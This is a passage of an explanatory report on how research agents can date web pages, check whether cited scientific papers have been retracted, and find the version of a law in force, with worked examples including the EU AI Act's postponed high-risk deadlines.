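An expiry boundary is only useful if the agent knows how old a page is. Most pages have no single reliable date. A page may have two dates in its code, another in its address and several more in its text, and they often disagree. Software can find the publication date of most news articles, but finding the period a page describes usually takes a model that reads the page and sometimes searches other sources.

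### Six places to look

Suppose an agent wants to date the trade magazine's article about Corran Pumps. It can look in these places:

1. **Meta tags.** These are labels in the page's code that a browser doesn't display. News sites often use one for the time of publication.
2. **Schema.org fields.** Schema.org is a shared vocabulary for describing pages to search engines. Its field datePublished would contain 14 March 2024 here, and dateModified would contain 2 September 2026, the day of the last edit.
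3. **Time elements.** HTML, the language of web pages, has a tag that marks a date in a form software can read. A page may have dozens of these, including one for each reader comment, so the first isn't always the article's own.
4. **The address.** Many news publishers put the date in it, as in "/2024/03/14/". It gives the day but not the hour, and usually stays the same when somebody edits the article.
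5. **The visible text.** There may be a date under the headline. Formats can be ambiguous: 03/04/2024 is 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States.
6. **The first capture by a web archive.** Archives such as the Wayback Machine save dated copies of pages. If the first copy of the article dates from 16 March 2024, the page existed by then.

None of these gives the content time of the headcount, 31 December 2023, because the article doesn't mention it.

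### When the dates disagree

*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the age of the pages cited by AI answer engines with the age of Google's results. It collects dates from each page's code and visible text, and prefers an explicit publication date to a modification date. *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (Klein, Balakireva and Van de Sompel, 2018) looks for dates in a page's address, its code, and early mentions of it on social media, and uses the earliest one it finds.

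Both rules give 14 March 2024 for the Corran article, which makes it 996 days old on 5 December 2026. By its modification date, it is 94 days old. The older date is safer for an ordinary article, because an edit rarely updates every fact. Using the older date fails for a page that somebody keeps up to date, such as a table of exchange rates that first appeared in 2015.

Archived copies can help show which kind of page it is. *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) describes an earlier method, by Jatowt and colleagues, that dates a single passage by finding the first archived copy that contains it. The software checks a copy from the middle of the series for the passage, then discards half of the remaining copies at each step. SalahEldeen and Nelson used the same kind of search to find when a link first appeared, and needed fewer than 15 steps even for a page with over 23,000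 copies. If the sentence about 1,200 employees is already in the copy from March 2024, the edit in September 2026 didn't introduce it. The method assumes that a passage stays on the page once added, and it only works for pages that an archive has saved often enough.

### How often the extracted date is wrong

SalahEldeen and Nelson built one of the early tools for dating any web page. It collected the dates when the page was first archived, first linked to from a tweet or another page, and first given a shortened Bitly address, along with the date Google last visited and the modification date reported by the website's server. It used the earliest of these as its estimate. On 1,200 pages whose real dates the researchers had established, it produced an estimate for 76% and got the exact day for 33%.

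They argued against relying on archives alone because many pages have no archived copy, archives often save a page long after it appears, and some withhold new copies for 6 to 12 months. The date a page's server reported was also unreliable, because many servers deliberately gave a recent date to attract search engines.

Extraction from the page itself now works much better, at least for pages that have a date. Barbaresi (2020), in *htmldate*, introduced a free tool that searches a page's code and text for its original or updated publication date. It has a fast mode and an extensive mode, which collects every possible date and then picks the best. The developers' htmldate results from June 2026 cover 1,000 pages with identifiable dates:

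| Mode | Precision: share of returned dates that are right | Recall: share of dates found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 92.4% | 92.7% | 86.1% |
| Extensive | 90.8% | 99.3% | 90.3% |

The best accuracy among the other tools in the comparison was 68%. In an outside check, htmldate got a similar result to before, finding the right date on 89% of 200 news pages, according to turbohtml's *From htmldate*, a guide to switching to a rival tool.

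Based on the figures in the table, the fast mode returns a wrong date for about 71 of the 1,000 pages and no date for about 68. The extensive mode returns a wrong date for about 91 and no date for 6, so it returns about 42 more correct dates but also about 20 more wrong ones. For a research agent, a wrong date can be worse than a missing one, because a missing date at least shows that the page needs another check.

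These results don't show what htmldate does with pages that have no identifiable date, because the test excluded them. If htmldate finds only a year and the user has asked for a full date, it fills in the middle of the year, so a page from January 2026 could appear to date from the summer. An agent should store "2026" as a year and treat the exact day as unknown.

### A page archived before its publication date

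A large reconstruction of news records shows what date errors look like outside a test set. The Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT) processes news articles from around the world, but an outage left a gap in its records from 14 June to 2 July 2025. *ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026) filled part of the gap with 281,620 articles from two web archives, the Wayback Machine and Common Crawl. It took each article's publication time from the page's code, or from a fallback method when the code didn't clearly show one.

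The archive had saved the pages for 8,062 of the articles (2.9%) before their stated publication times. Klimin suggests that either the software extracted the wrong date or the page changed after the archive saved it.

The true share of wrong dates is probably higher than 2.9%, because this check can only catch dates that are too late. An article from 20 June with an extracted date of 15 June would pass, since the archive copy would still come after the stated date. An agent can still run the check with little effort, and it should doubt a stated publication date if an archived copy is older.

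Another 15.7% of the articles had a day but no time. The software put most of these at midnight, which created a false burst of news at the start of each day. An error of a few hours hardly matters for a claim about a company's headcount, but it does for one about a share price or an election count. GDELT's own timestamps record when the database processed an article, not when it was published. Where a publication time was available for comparison, the typical delay was about two hours.

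### Pages with no date

Software often finds no date at all. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen and colleagues put 100 questions about consumer electronics and 100 about cars to three answer engines and to Google. The table shows how many of the resulting pages they could date, and the median age of those pages:

| Engine | Electronics: pages dated | Electronics: median age | Cars: pages dated | Cars: median age |
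|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 93% | 62 days | 61% | 148 days |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 80 days | 73% | 162 days |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 63% | 90 days | 43% | 217 days |
| Google | 62% | 130 days | 44% | 493 days |

The answer engines seem to cite newer pages than Google returns, but the median ages leave out every undated page. For questions about cars, 519 of Google's 932 pages had no usable date, so Google's real median could be far below or far above 493 days, depending on how old those pages are.

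The team therefore also calculated a coverage-adjusted freshness score. For n dated pages, the basic score is

F = (1/n) · Σ 1/(1 + ageᵢ)

where ageᵢ is the age of page i in days. A page from today scores 1, a page from yesterday 0.5 and a page from 99 days ago 0.01. The adjusted score is F multiplied by coverage, the share of all the collected pages that have a date.

Suppose a report cites ten pages, and software can date eight of them, which are 1, 4, 9, 19, 49, 99, 199 and 399 days old. Their scores are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.8875. Dividing by eight gives F = 0.111, and multiplying that by the coverage of 0.8 gives 0.089.

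Dividing the total by all ten pages gives the same result, because n cancels out. The adjustment therefore gives every undated page a score of zero, as if it were infinitely old. This stops an engine from getting a higher freshness score merely because its older pages have no dates, but it also lowers the score of an engine whose undated pages are new.

The score also depends heavily on the few newest pages. In the example, yesterday's page contributes more than half of the total. This may be why GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Claude for electronics, even though its median page was 18 days older. Using the formula to reward a research agent would raise a more basic problem, because it doesn't account for how quickly the answer changes.

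An agent that silently drops undated pages can lose sources it needs. Klein and colleagues discarded any page they could not date, which was reasonable for collecting news about a particular event. But a research agent may need the official text of a law or a company's own description of its products, and such pages often have no date. The agent should keep the page, record its date as unknown, and look for evidence that narrows down when it was written. For example, if an archive saved the same sentence in 2022, the sentence is at least that old. If the answer changes over time, the agent can then search for a newer source.

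### One date for a page that keeps changing

Many pages have no single correct date because people add to them every day. Researchers who test AI forecasters have had to deal with this problem, since they ask an agent to predict an event whose outcome is already known and try to hide everything written after a chosen cutoff date. A research agent has to avoid information that is too old instead, but this also depends on knowing when the text was written.

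Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* that asking a search engine for pages from before the cutoff is not enough to exclude later information. A search engine assigns each address one estimated date, which may be when the page first appeared, when the engine first indexed it, or a date in its text. Yahoo Finance's page of past Apple share prices, for example, gets an old date even though its table includes the latest trading day. An ordinary article can also keep an old date after an editor adds an event's outcome.

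Chai and colleagues instead have a language model read each search result and page, and remove anything that contains later information or gives away the answer. When they asked a GPT-5.4 agent for the highest price of Apple shares on 23 January 2026, it gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three attempts with unrestricted web access. With the filter, its answers ranged from $250.90 to $252.40. Across five models, the filter lowered forecasting scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100. The drop shows how much the agents had relied on later information, but not how much of that information a date filter alone would have removed.

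The researchers checked the filter by labelling samples of its decisions. It blocked all 41 full pages that it should have, along with 14 harmless ones. On search results, it caught 24 of 26 leaks. One of the two it missed had a publication date of April 2019, but its summary covered cinema takings from March 2026. A research agent that trusted that date would wrongly reject a recent page as seven years old.

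The filter in *Agentic Time Machine* lets through pages whose timing is unclear. In one test, the agent took its answer from an undated LinkedIn post, which gave a closing value for the Nikkei 225, a Japanese share index, for the wrong day.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, withhold such pages. They use the search engine's date limit only to narrow the candidates, then fetch each page and have a model judge its current text. The model first removes lists of recommended articles and live widgets, because a new headline in a sidebar would make an old article look recent. It can search the web when the timing is unclear. They don't show it the question the agent is trying to answer, so it can't favour pages that point to a particular outcome. In the runs with only this filtered search, the model withheld 16% of 302,561 pages.

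The team also had the model review 3,087 pages twice, with less and with more reasoning, and it reached the same decision on 95.7% of them. Less reasoning therefore worked nearly as well, but the agreement doesn't prove that either setting is right, since both may miss the same leaks.

Combining several methods of excluding information from after a cutoff date still lets some through. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used a search engine's date filter, a model that looks for leaks, date limits on data tools, and a block on the websites that publish the answers. A second model found information from after the cutoff in 1.5% of the search results that got through.

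A research agent could do the same and date the passage it wants to cite instead of the whole page. On a page of share prices, for example, the relevant date is the one in the same row as the price. Reading every page with a model takes more compute than running a tool like htmldate, so an agent could do so only for answers that change quickly and pages with missing or conflicting dates.

### Baidu's content-time agent

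In Baidu's search system, Zhong and colleagues use an agent to estimate content time directly when a page's stated dates are missing, unreliable or contradictory. The agent receives the page's text and can reason about the evidence, search for more, or give a date. If the text contains a clear date for the information, the agent extracts it and converts it to a standard format. Otherwise, it searches the web and compares the page with the titles, summaries, text and publication dates of the results. It updates its estimate after each search, up to a fixed limit, and then gives a single day as its answer.

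Much of the difficulty is in ignoring the wrong dates. An article about a new policy may mention when the previous one began, when a minister gave a speech, and when the page was last edited. The agent has to separate these from the time the information describes. It also has to recognise signs that the page is a copy of an older one. It treats the publication dates of search results only as clues.

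For the Corran article, such an agent could search for the figure of 1,200 employees, find it in the company's accounts for 2023, and give 31 December 2023 as the content time.

The team trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. A second model, the critic, estimates the expected reward, and PPO reinforces actions that do better than this estimate while limiting how much each update can change the agent. One part of the reward depends on how close the estimated date is to the correct one. The agent can learn more from this than from a right-or-wrong score, because an estimate that is two days off can score higher than one that is two years off. The other part discourages unnecessary searches but encourages the agent to gather evidence when it needs some, whereas the rewards for research agents described earlier only count searches. The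 paper gives no formula for either part.

In one of its examples, a user asks on 30 August 2026 who the spokesperson is for Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain. A page published on 14 August 2026 reports that the company has signed the skier Eileen Gu. A page from August 2024 reports the appointment of the actress Liu Yifei. A system that prefers recent publication dates would choose Gu. Baidu's agent finds by searching that the news about Gu dates from 2021, and the system confirms that Liu still has the role. The date of the news rules out Gu only when combined with an expiry boundary between the two appointments.

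Replacing publication time with content time raised the share of answers that passed Baidu's automatic evaluation by 4.1 percentage points. In blind comparisons, people preferred the new answers more often than the old ones, by 3.5 points. The share of retrieved pages that were both useful and trustworthy rose by 2.1 points. These results are good evidence that content time is worth estimating, but they measure the whole search system. Zhong and colleagues don't report how often the agent's dates are correct, so readers can't compare its accuracy directly with htmldate's.

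The agent can't yet recover the period during which a rule applies, the sequence of versions a document belongs to, the status of a policy, or the stage an event has reached. A single date is enough for a headcount, but a rule needs at least a start and an end date. Estimating content time therefore doesn't solve the passport fee problem. The page counts as current whether the agent dates it to the vote in June 2026 or to the start of the new fee in January 2027, because both dates are later than the expiry boundary.

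## Checking whether a scientific paper has been retracted

A research agent can look up whether a scientific paper has been retracted, because journals announce retractions and a free public database collects the announcements. This makes retraction one of the easiest temporal checks to automate. A paper's age doesn't show whether it still counts as evidence, since a trial from 2005 may be the best available on its question and a journal may already have retracted one from last year.

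### What journals do about a flawed paper

When a journal finds a mistake in a paper, it can publish a correction and leave the rest of the paper unchanged. If the flaws are too serious for a correction, it retracts the paper. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a guideline from a US standards body for publishers and libraries, uses a definition of retraction that covers honest errors as well as misconduct.

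An expression of concern warns readers about possible problems with a paper. An editor may issue one when there are serious doubts but the authors' institution hasn't finished investigating, according to the Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature*. A correction or retraction may follow, or the concern may turn out to be mistaken. If nobody can settle the matter, the notice can stay on the paper permanently.

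Some findings still hold after the paper that reported them is retracted. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*, a set of rules for medical journals, allows a journal to retract a paper over an honest error and republish a changed version, if the science appears valid and the new version passes review. An agent that finds such a retraction should cite the new version instead of dropping the claim.

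The idea behind a retracted paper may still be right, even if there is no new version. *Science Translational Medicine* retracted a 2022 paper on a coronavirus vaccine after an investigation found fabricated data and falsified images in three figures. In UA.News' *Journal retracts Francis Crick Institute vaccine paper*, a virologist points out that the retraction doesn't disprove the idea behind the vaccine, which was to target a part of the virus that changes slowly. An agent could still report that researchers are pursuing the idea, but it would need a different source to claim that the idea works.

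### Why researchers keep citing retracted papers

Only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction, according to *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025), a presentation by a librarian who co-chaired the group behind the guideline. Some authors who don't acknowledge the retraction probably never saw the notice. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) suggests that they may have used a copy archived before the retraction or a Wikipedia page that relies on the paper.

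Publishers also mark retractions inconsistently. According to NISO, some publishers delete a retracted paper's catalogue record instead of updating it, and others give the paper and its retraction notice the same DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code for a publication). The same retraction can be clearly marked on one website but not on another, so an agent may see no warning on the copy its search returns.

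The guideline is meant to fix this. The organisation approved it on 26 June 2024 and published it the next day, as NISO's *CREC (Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern) Standing Committee* page records. It asks publishers to:

- put "RETRACTED:" before the title, with the colon, so that nobody mistakes a dental paper called "Retracted Teeth" for a withdrawn one;
- watermark the PDF and print the date of retraction at the top of its pages;
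- make the retraction notice free to read, and link the notice and the paper to each other.

The label in the title is the most useful sign for an agent, because it is likely to survive when software converts a page to plain text, while a watermark may be lost. Expressions of concern are harder to spot because publishers don't generally change the title or watermark the PDF for them. The guideline is voluntary, so a paper with no label may still have been retracted.

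### The Retraction Watch database

Retraction Watch, a blog that reports on withdrawn research, built the largest public database of retractions. Crossref, the non-profit with which many publishers register their papers' DOIs, announced on 12 September 2023 that it had acquired the database and made it free to use (Crossref, 2023). At the time the database held 43,000 retractions and Crossref's own records held 14,000, according to EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023). With the overlap removed, the total was about 50,000.

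By late 2026 the database had grown to over 68,000 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*. Journals retracted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. Still, retractions have made up less than 0.22% of papers every year, according to UA.News' *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions*.

Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation explains that staff search publishers' websites and scholarly databases for retractions and update a list of them every working day. Anyone can download the list as a single file, and software can query it through Crossref's API. The list also contains corrections and expressions of concern, but covers these less completely.

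### From a cited link to a retraction record

Suppose an agent has cited a medical trial and wants to check it. The lookup has five steps:

1. Find the paper's DOI, which is often in the link or in the page's code. A PubMed ID, the paper's number in the main US index of medical research, also works. If the page has neither, the agent can search Crossref for the title and authors.
2. Search for the DOI in the database's column of original papers. The retraction notice normally has a DOI of its own, in another column. In Crossref's API, the notice's record has a field called "update-to", which contains the DOI of the retracted paper, so the agent should search for notices that point to its paper.
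3. Read the type of notice: retraction, correction, expression of concern or reinstatement. A reinstatement reverses an earlier retraction, so an agent that finds several notices should put them in order of date.
4. Compare the date of the retraction with the date of the report. Someone scoring a report from 2022 shouldn't blame the agent for a retraction in 2023.
5. Read the reason, which the database takes from a fixed list. Fabricated data removes the support for a finding. If the publisher retracted a paper because it had printed the wrong version, the finding may survive in the right one.

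For example, Crossref lists a notice of type "retraction", dated 22 April 2023, for the paper with the DOI 10.1177/1758835920922055. The retraction appears twice because the publisher and Retraction Watch both reported it, but an agent should count it once.

A developer can keep a copy of the downloadable file on the training computers and check every cited paper against it, which avoids the cost and delay of live searches during training. Each record has a date, so the developer can later repeat the check as of the same day. The results may differ slightly, because a retraction from March might not reach the database until May.

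The copy needs regular updates. Retraction data can also go out of date without the developer noticing. Crossref warns in *Retraction Watch data in Labs* that an experimental service it used to offer now returns old records. A program that still uses this service would report recently retracted papers as sound.

### Tests of models that answer from memory

An agent could skip the lookup if its model could identify retracted papers from its training alone. Thelwall tested whether models could do this, using 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so there was a good chance that the data covered the retractions.

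Three open models without web access used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as retracted or not. GPT OSS 120B correctly identified 29 of the retracted papers (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). The models classified the rest as not retracted.

All three models recognised the same 14 papers as retracted. If their answers had been independent, the expected number would have been about 0.5, so the models had learned something about a few well-known retractions. But their explanations for the retractions were usually wrong, and when they answered that a paper hadn't been retracted, their only reason was often that the abstract didn't mention a retraction.

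Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 valid papers from eight journals. Given the full text, they wrongly reported 55 retractions in about 49,000 usable answers. In nearly half of the full-text runs, the models gave no answer or ignored the required format. Given only titles and abstracts, as in the main test, they wrongly reported 28 retractions, or 0.06% of usable answers.

Even this low rate of false flags is a problem because retractions are rare. Suppose 20 papers in a random sample of 10,000 have been retracted. If a model recognises 15% of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of the rest, it will flag about three retracted papers and six valid ones. In practice it would probably do worse, since most retractions are less famous than the ones in the test.

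The models did much better when a paper was labeled as retracted. The journals' collection mistakenly included three retracted papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". When the three models read the full texts, eight of their nine answers about these papers were right. A model can therefore use a retraction record if it is given one.

Reading a paper closely can't replace checking its retraction record. When Thelwall asked the same models whether papers contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma reported errors in at least 97% of the papers from every journal. Journals retract few papers, so a model that reports errors in nearly all papers can't pick out the retracted ones.

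### Tests of chatbots and research tools

Users rarely ask whether a paper has been retracted, so an earlier experiment by Thelwall and colleagues left the question out. They gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 papers and asked it 30 times to assess the quality of each. Journals had retracted 173, and the others had drawn serious criticism. *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* in The Scientist reports that none of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or a concern. According to Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted*, 190 of the papers got ratings at or near "world leading" or "internationally excellent".

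Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which ones had been retracted. The list contained 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist with one of the longest records of retractions, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 by other researchers called J. Boldt. On average the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of the other researchers' papers as retracted.

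The gap between those two error rates suggests that the chatbots judged the papers partly by their author's reputation. When the team retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had become vague warnings such as "worth double-checking", which Metze considers useless in practice.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on tasks closer to a research agent's work. Between June and September 2025, they asked the tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited on the Retraction Watch list and five retracted recently. They asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it.

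| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers cited without a warning in the topic overviews (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools, which are made for researchers, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of these tools search fixed collections of papers that their makers don't regularly update with retractions. The overview scores may be too high for all nine tools, because a tool also passed if it didn't mention the paper. The test used only 15 papers, so small differences between tools mean little.

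These experiments are good evidence against relying on a model's memory, but they don't show how often a current agent with web access would find a retraction if instructed to look. Only Thelwall's test of open models clearly ruled out web access. Labenbacher and colleagues didn't record which tools had searched the web for which answers, and Retraction Watch and the two magazines don't report whether the chatbots in the other tests could search it. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier.

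### When the lookup finds nothing

An empty result can mean that the paper has not been retracted or that the lookup missed the notice. Some records in the database have no DOI for the original paper, so the field is blank or contains the word "unavailable". A missing PubMed ID may appear as 0. A program that matches one missing value with another could flag a valid paper that has no DOI. The agent should ignore these values and compare titles, authors and dates instead.

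Preprints cause a similar problem. A preprint is a version of a paper that its authors post online, usually before a journal reviews it, and it often has its own DOI. If the journal later retracts its version, a search for the preprint's DOI may not show the retraction. NISO asks publishers to consider telling preprint servers about retractions, but acknowledges that they may not know where all the copies are. An agent that cites a preprint should look for the journal version and check that DOI too.

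Sometimes a lookup finds no notice because the journal hasn't acted yet. On 4 December 2026, Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* reported that the *American Economic Review* had retracted a 2019 paper about a work programme in postwar Italy, after an expert on typefaces noticed lettering in its images that was too modern for the period. For about seven years before that, a lookup would have found no retraction.

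When journals retract a paper, they do so on average about 2.4 years after publishing it. Suppose retractions followed the constant-rate formula used earlier for facts that change, with τ = 2.4. The share of eventual retractions that had happened after t years would be 1 − exp(−t/2.4), or about 19% after six months and 88% after five years. Finding no retraction notice is therefore weaker evidence that a paper is sound when the paper is new, although the risk for any single paper is small.

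Journals don't usually disclose when they learned of a problem (文, 2026, *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, a Chinese news report), so nobody knows how much of the delay comes after someone has raised a doubt. *Corrections and Retractions*, which the US National Academies published on 24 November 2026, recommends changes that would shorten the process. It proposes that editors assess a concern within 4 weeks, publish at least an interim notice or be deciding what to do within 12 weeks, and resolve most cases within 25 weeks.

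Until then, an agent can look for an expression of concern or for criticism on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. It could also use a model that predicts retractions. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on the abstracts of medical papers and the reputations of their authors, institutions and journals. The model scored an average F1 of 0.76 on five test sets, but between 22% and 39% of the papers in those sets were retracted. Retractions are far rarer in the ordinary literature, so a much larger share of the model's warnings would be false there. The team also found that reputation data can bias the predictions, which could lead to unfair warnings about less established researchers. A prediction like this justifies looking for a second source, but it isn't enough to tell the reader that a paper is unsound.

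### Reviews that rest on a retracted trial

An agent often cites a review instead of the original trials. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials into a weighted average. If a journal retracts one of those trials, the review can remain published without a notice, so a lookup of the review's DOI will not show the retraction.

Suppose a review combines five trials of a drug and finds that it lowers blood pressure by 5.2 points. One trial, which found a reduction of 10 points, has 40% of the weight, and its journal later retracts it. If θ is the combined result, w the retracted trial's share of the weight and θ₁ its own result, the average of the other trials is

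(θ − w · θ₁) / (1 − w) = (5.2 − 0.4 · 10) / 0.6 = 2

The drug now seems to lower blood pressure by only 2 points, although the review still supports the figure of 5.2 word for word. (The formula assumes that the other trials keep the same weights relative to one another. Some methods of meta-analysis recalculate these when a trial drops out.)

When a paper is retracted, NISO asks publishers, where feasible, to inform the people responsible for related work, such as a meta-analysis that includes the retracted data. Those people decide what to do and may do nothing, so an agent checking a review should also check the papers in its reference list. With a local copy of the database, a hundred lookups take hardly longer than one.

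Finding out whether the conclusion depends on the retracted trial takes more work. A review may cite a trial only to explain why it excluded it, or mention it in the introduction. A model has to read how the review uses the trial and, if possible, find the trial's weight in the pooled result. The agent can probably keep the claim and mention the problem if the weight is 2%, but it should look for a newer review or recalculate the result without the trial if the weight is 40%. A clinical guideline based on the review can have the same problem.

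### Citing a paper because a journal retracted it

Some reports should cite retracted papers. A history of the claim that vaccines cause autism, for example, has to mention the 1998 *Lancet* paper that helped start it. Labenbacher and colleagues point out that retracted papers can be relevant to questions about history or research methods, and suggest that general-purpose AI tools should clearly state a paper's status instead of always excluding the paper.

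Whether it is acceptable to cite a retracted paper depends on the sentence around the citation. "A 1998 paper, which the journal retracted in 2010, claimed to find a link" is accurate and tells the reader about the retraction. "Research has found a link", with the same citation, is misleading. A database lookup would return the same match for both sentences, so any penalty for citing a retracted paper would need a judge that reads the sentence as well as the record.

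An agent could also defend a citation by arguing that the flaw is in another part of the paper. UA.News reports that the National Academies' panel rejects a similar argument from authors who object to a retraction, because a problem in one part of a study can cast doubt on the rest. The agent's argument is stronger if the retraction has nothing to do with the data. For example, if a journal retracted a paper because the authors had already published it elsewhere, the agent can cite the first version after checking that one too.

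## Finding the law, court ruling or clinical guideline now in force

A law goes out of date when a parliament amends it, a court ruling when a higher court overrules it, and a clinical guideline when a medical body revises it. The old text usually stays online unchanged because people still need it. For example, a court hearing a dispute about events in 2017 may have to apply the law as it stood in 2017.

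Some publishers label old versions. The UK's official legislation website shows the *Compulsory Purchase (Vesting Declarations) Act 1981* (2016) as it stood on 10 August 2016, with a notice that a newer version replaced it on 3 February 2017. A copy of that version on a law firm's website may not have the notice, so an agent has to look for the later version itself.

### Consolidated versions

A legislature usually changes a law by passing another one, with instructions such as "replace point (c) of Article 113 with the following". Anyone who reads only the original law will miss the change. A consolidated version combines the original text with its amendments and corrections in one document.

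EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, lists all the consolidated versions of an act and tags each passage with the act it comes from, so an agent can see whether an amendment changed the sentence it wants to cite. According to EUR-Lex's *Exploring a consolidated text*, a notice at the top of a version warns of changes it may not include yet. Consolidated versions have no legal effect, so a report on EU law should also cite the amending act.

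Each version has a start date, which also appears in its link. According to EUR-Lex's *Consolidation methodology*, this is normally the date the amendment begins to apply, or the date it entered into force if the amendment specifies no other date. The start date is therefore more reliable than the publication date for finding which version covers a given day.

Consolidated versions can lag behind the law. The editors of the UK website aim to add each amendment within three months of its taking effect and are usually much quicker, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Until then, a box at the top of the page lists the outstanding changes. But adding a new act's effects to that list typically takes four to eight weeks, so for a while both the text and the warning can be out of date. Software can also read the warning through the site's API, which has a field for changes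 that the editors know about but haven't yet applied, according to its *Limitations* page.

Germany has no official, machine-readable archive of past versions of its statutes, according to *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026). The paper's study of how models handle old and new law relied on a privately run website instead.

A new law can also replace an old one without expressly repealing it. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a test of models on changing legal standards, includes cases in which a later law does this by setting new thresholds or tax brackets. An agent that searches only for a notice of repeal would miss such changes, so it should also search for newer laws on the same subject.

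### Commencement dates and transitional rules

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on the limits of legal search systems, divides a law's life into enactment, publication, a waiting period, a period of validity and termination. The £55 passport fee in the earlier example is still in its waiting period on 5 December 2026.

In the UK, a minister often sets a law's starting date later, in a commencement order. The official page for the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024) explains that a provision is "prospective" if it has never come into force, or if its text is due to change but the change has no date yet. A quotation from a prospective provision can match the text on the official website and still not describe the law in force.

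Transitional rules determine which cases the old law still covers. A new tenancy law might apply only to contracts signed after it takes effect, so two tenants who ask the same question on the same day could need different answers. For many legal questions, the agent therefore needs to know when the events happened as well as the date of the report. It should normally use the version of the law in force at the time of the events.

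That rule has exceptions. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), which tests models on disputes drawn from real judgments, includes cases where a newer law applies to earlier events. Many countries, for instance, let a defendant benefit from a lighter penalty introduced after the offence. In such cases, filtering the versions of a law by date alone would select the wrong one.

### The EU AI Act's dates for high-risk systems

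Suppose a user asks on 5 December 2026 whether the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems apply yet. The agent opens the version of the AI Act that the EU published on 12 July 2024. Article 113 makes the act apply from 2 August 2026, with a few exceptions. One exception delays the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products until 2 August 2027, but none delays the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. The agent writes "The duties for Annex III systems have applied since 2 August 2026" and cites the act.

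This claim is false, although a judge would mark it as supported and its source is the official text of the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. It appeared on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties were due to begin.

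| High-risk systems | Start date in the 2024 text | Start date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates.

Several reasonable checks would miss the error. EUR-Lex correctly lists the 2024 act as "In force", because the amendment changed the act without repealing it. A second official page could seem to confirm the old date, because a May 2026 copy of the European Commission timeline, at a different address, still has the Annex III duties starting in August 2026. Preferring a recently saved page would not be enough either. A copy of activemind.legal's *Article 113* saved on 10 August 2026, two weeks after the amendment took effect, still has the original wording.

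The following lookups would catch it:

1. **Find the consolidated versions.** The act's number on EUR-Lex is 32024R1689. One consolidated version has the number 02024R1689-20260727, and the last eight digits are its start date. A version this much newer than the 2024 text shows that something has changed.
2. **Identify the amendment.** The list of acts at the top of the consolidated version leads to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.
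3. **Read the same article again.** Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 113 from this version. The agent has to read the article itself, because the consolidated text also contains duties that don't apply yet.
4. **Read the transitional rules.** Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
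5. **Look for further changes.** The agent should check the notice at the top of the consolidated version and search for newer amendments, since the EU could move the dates again before December 2027.

The agent could then write, "The duties for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, after a July 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026." The agent can still cite the original act for the date legislators first chose, but it needs the amendment or the consolidated version for the current date.

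### Court rulings and citators

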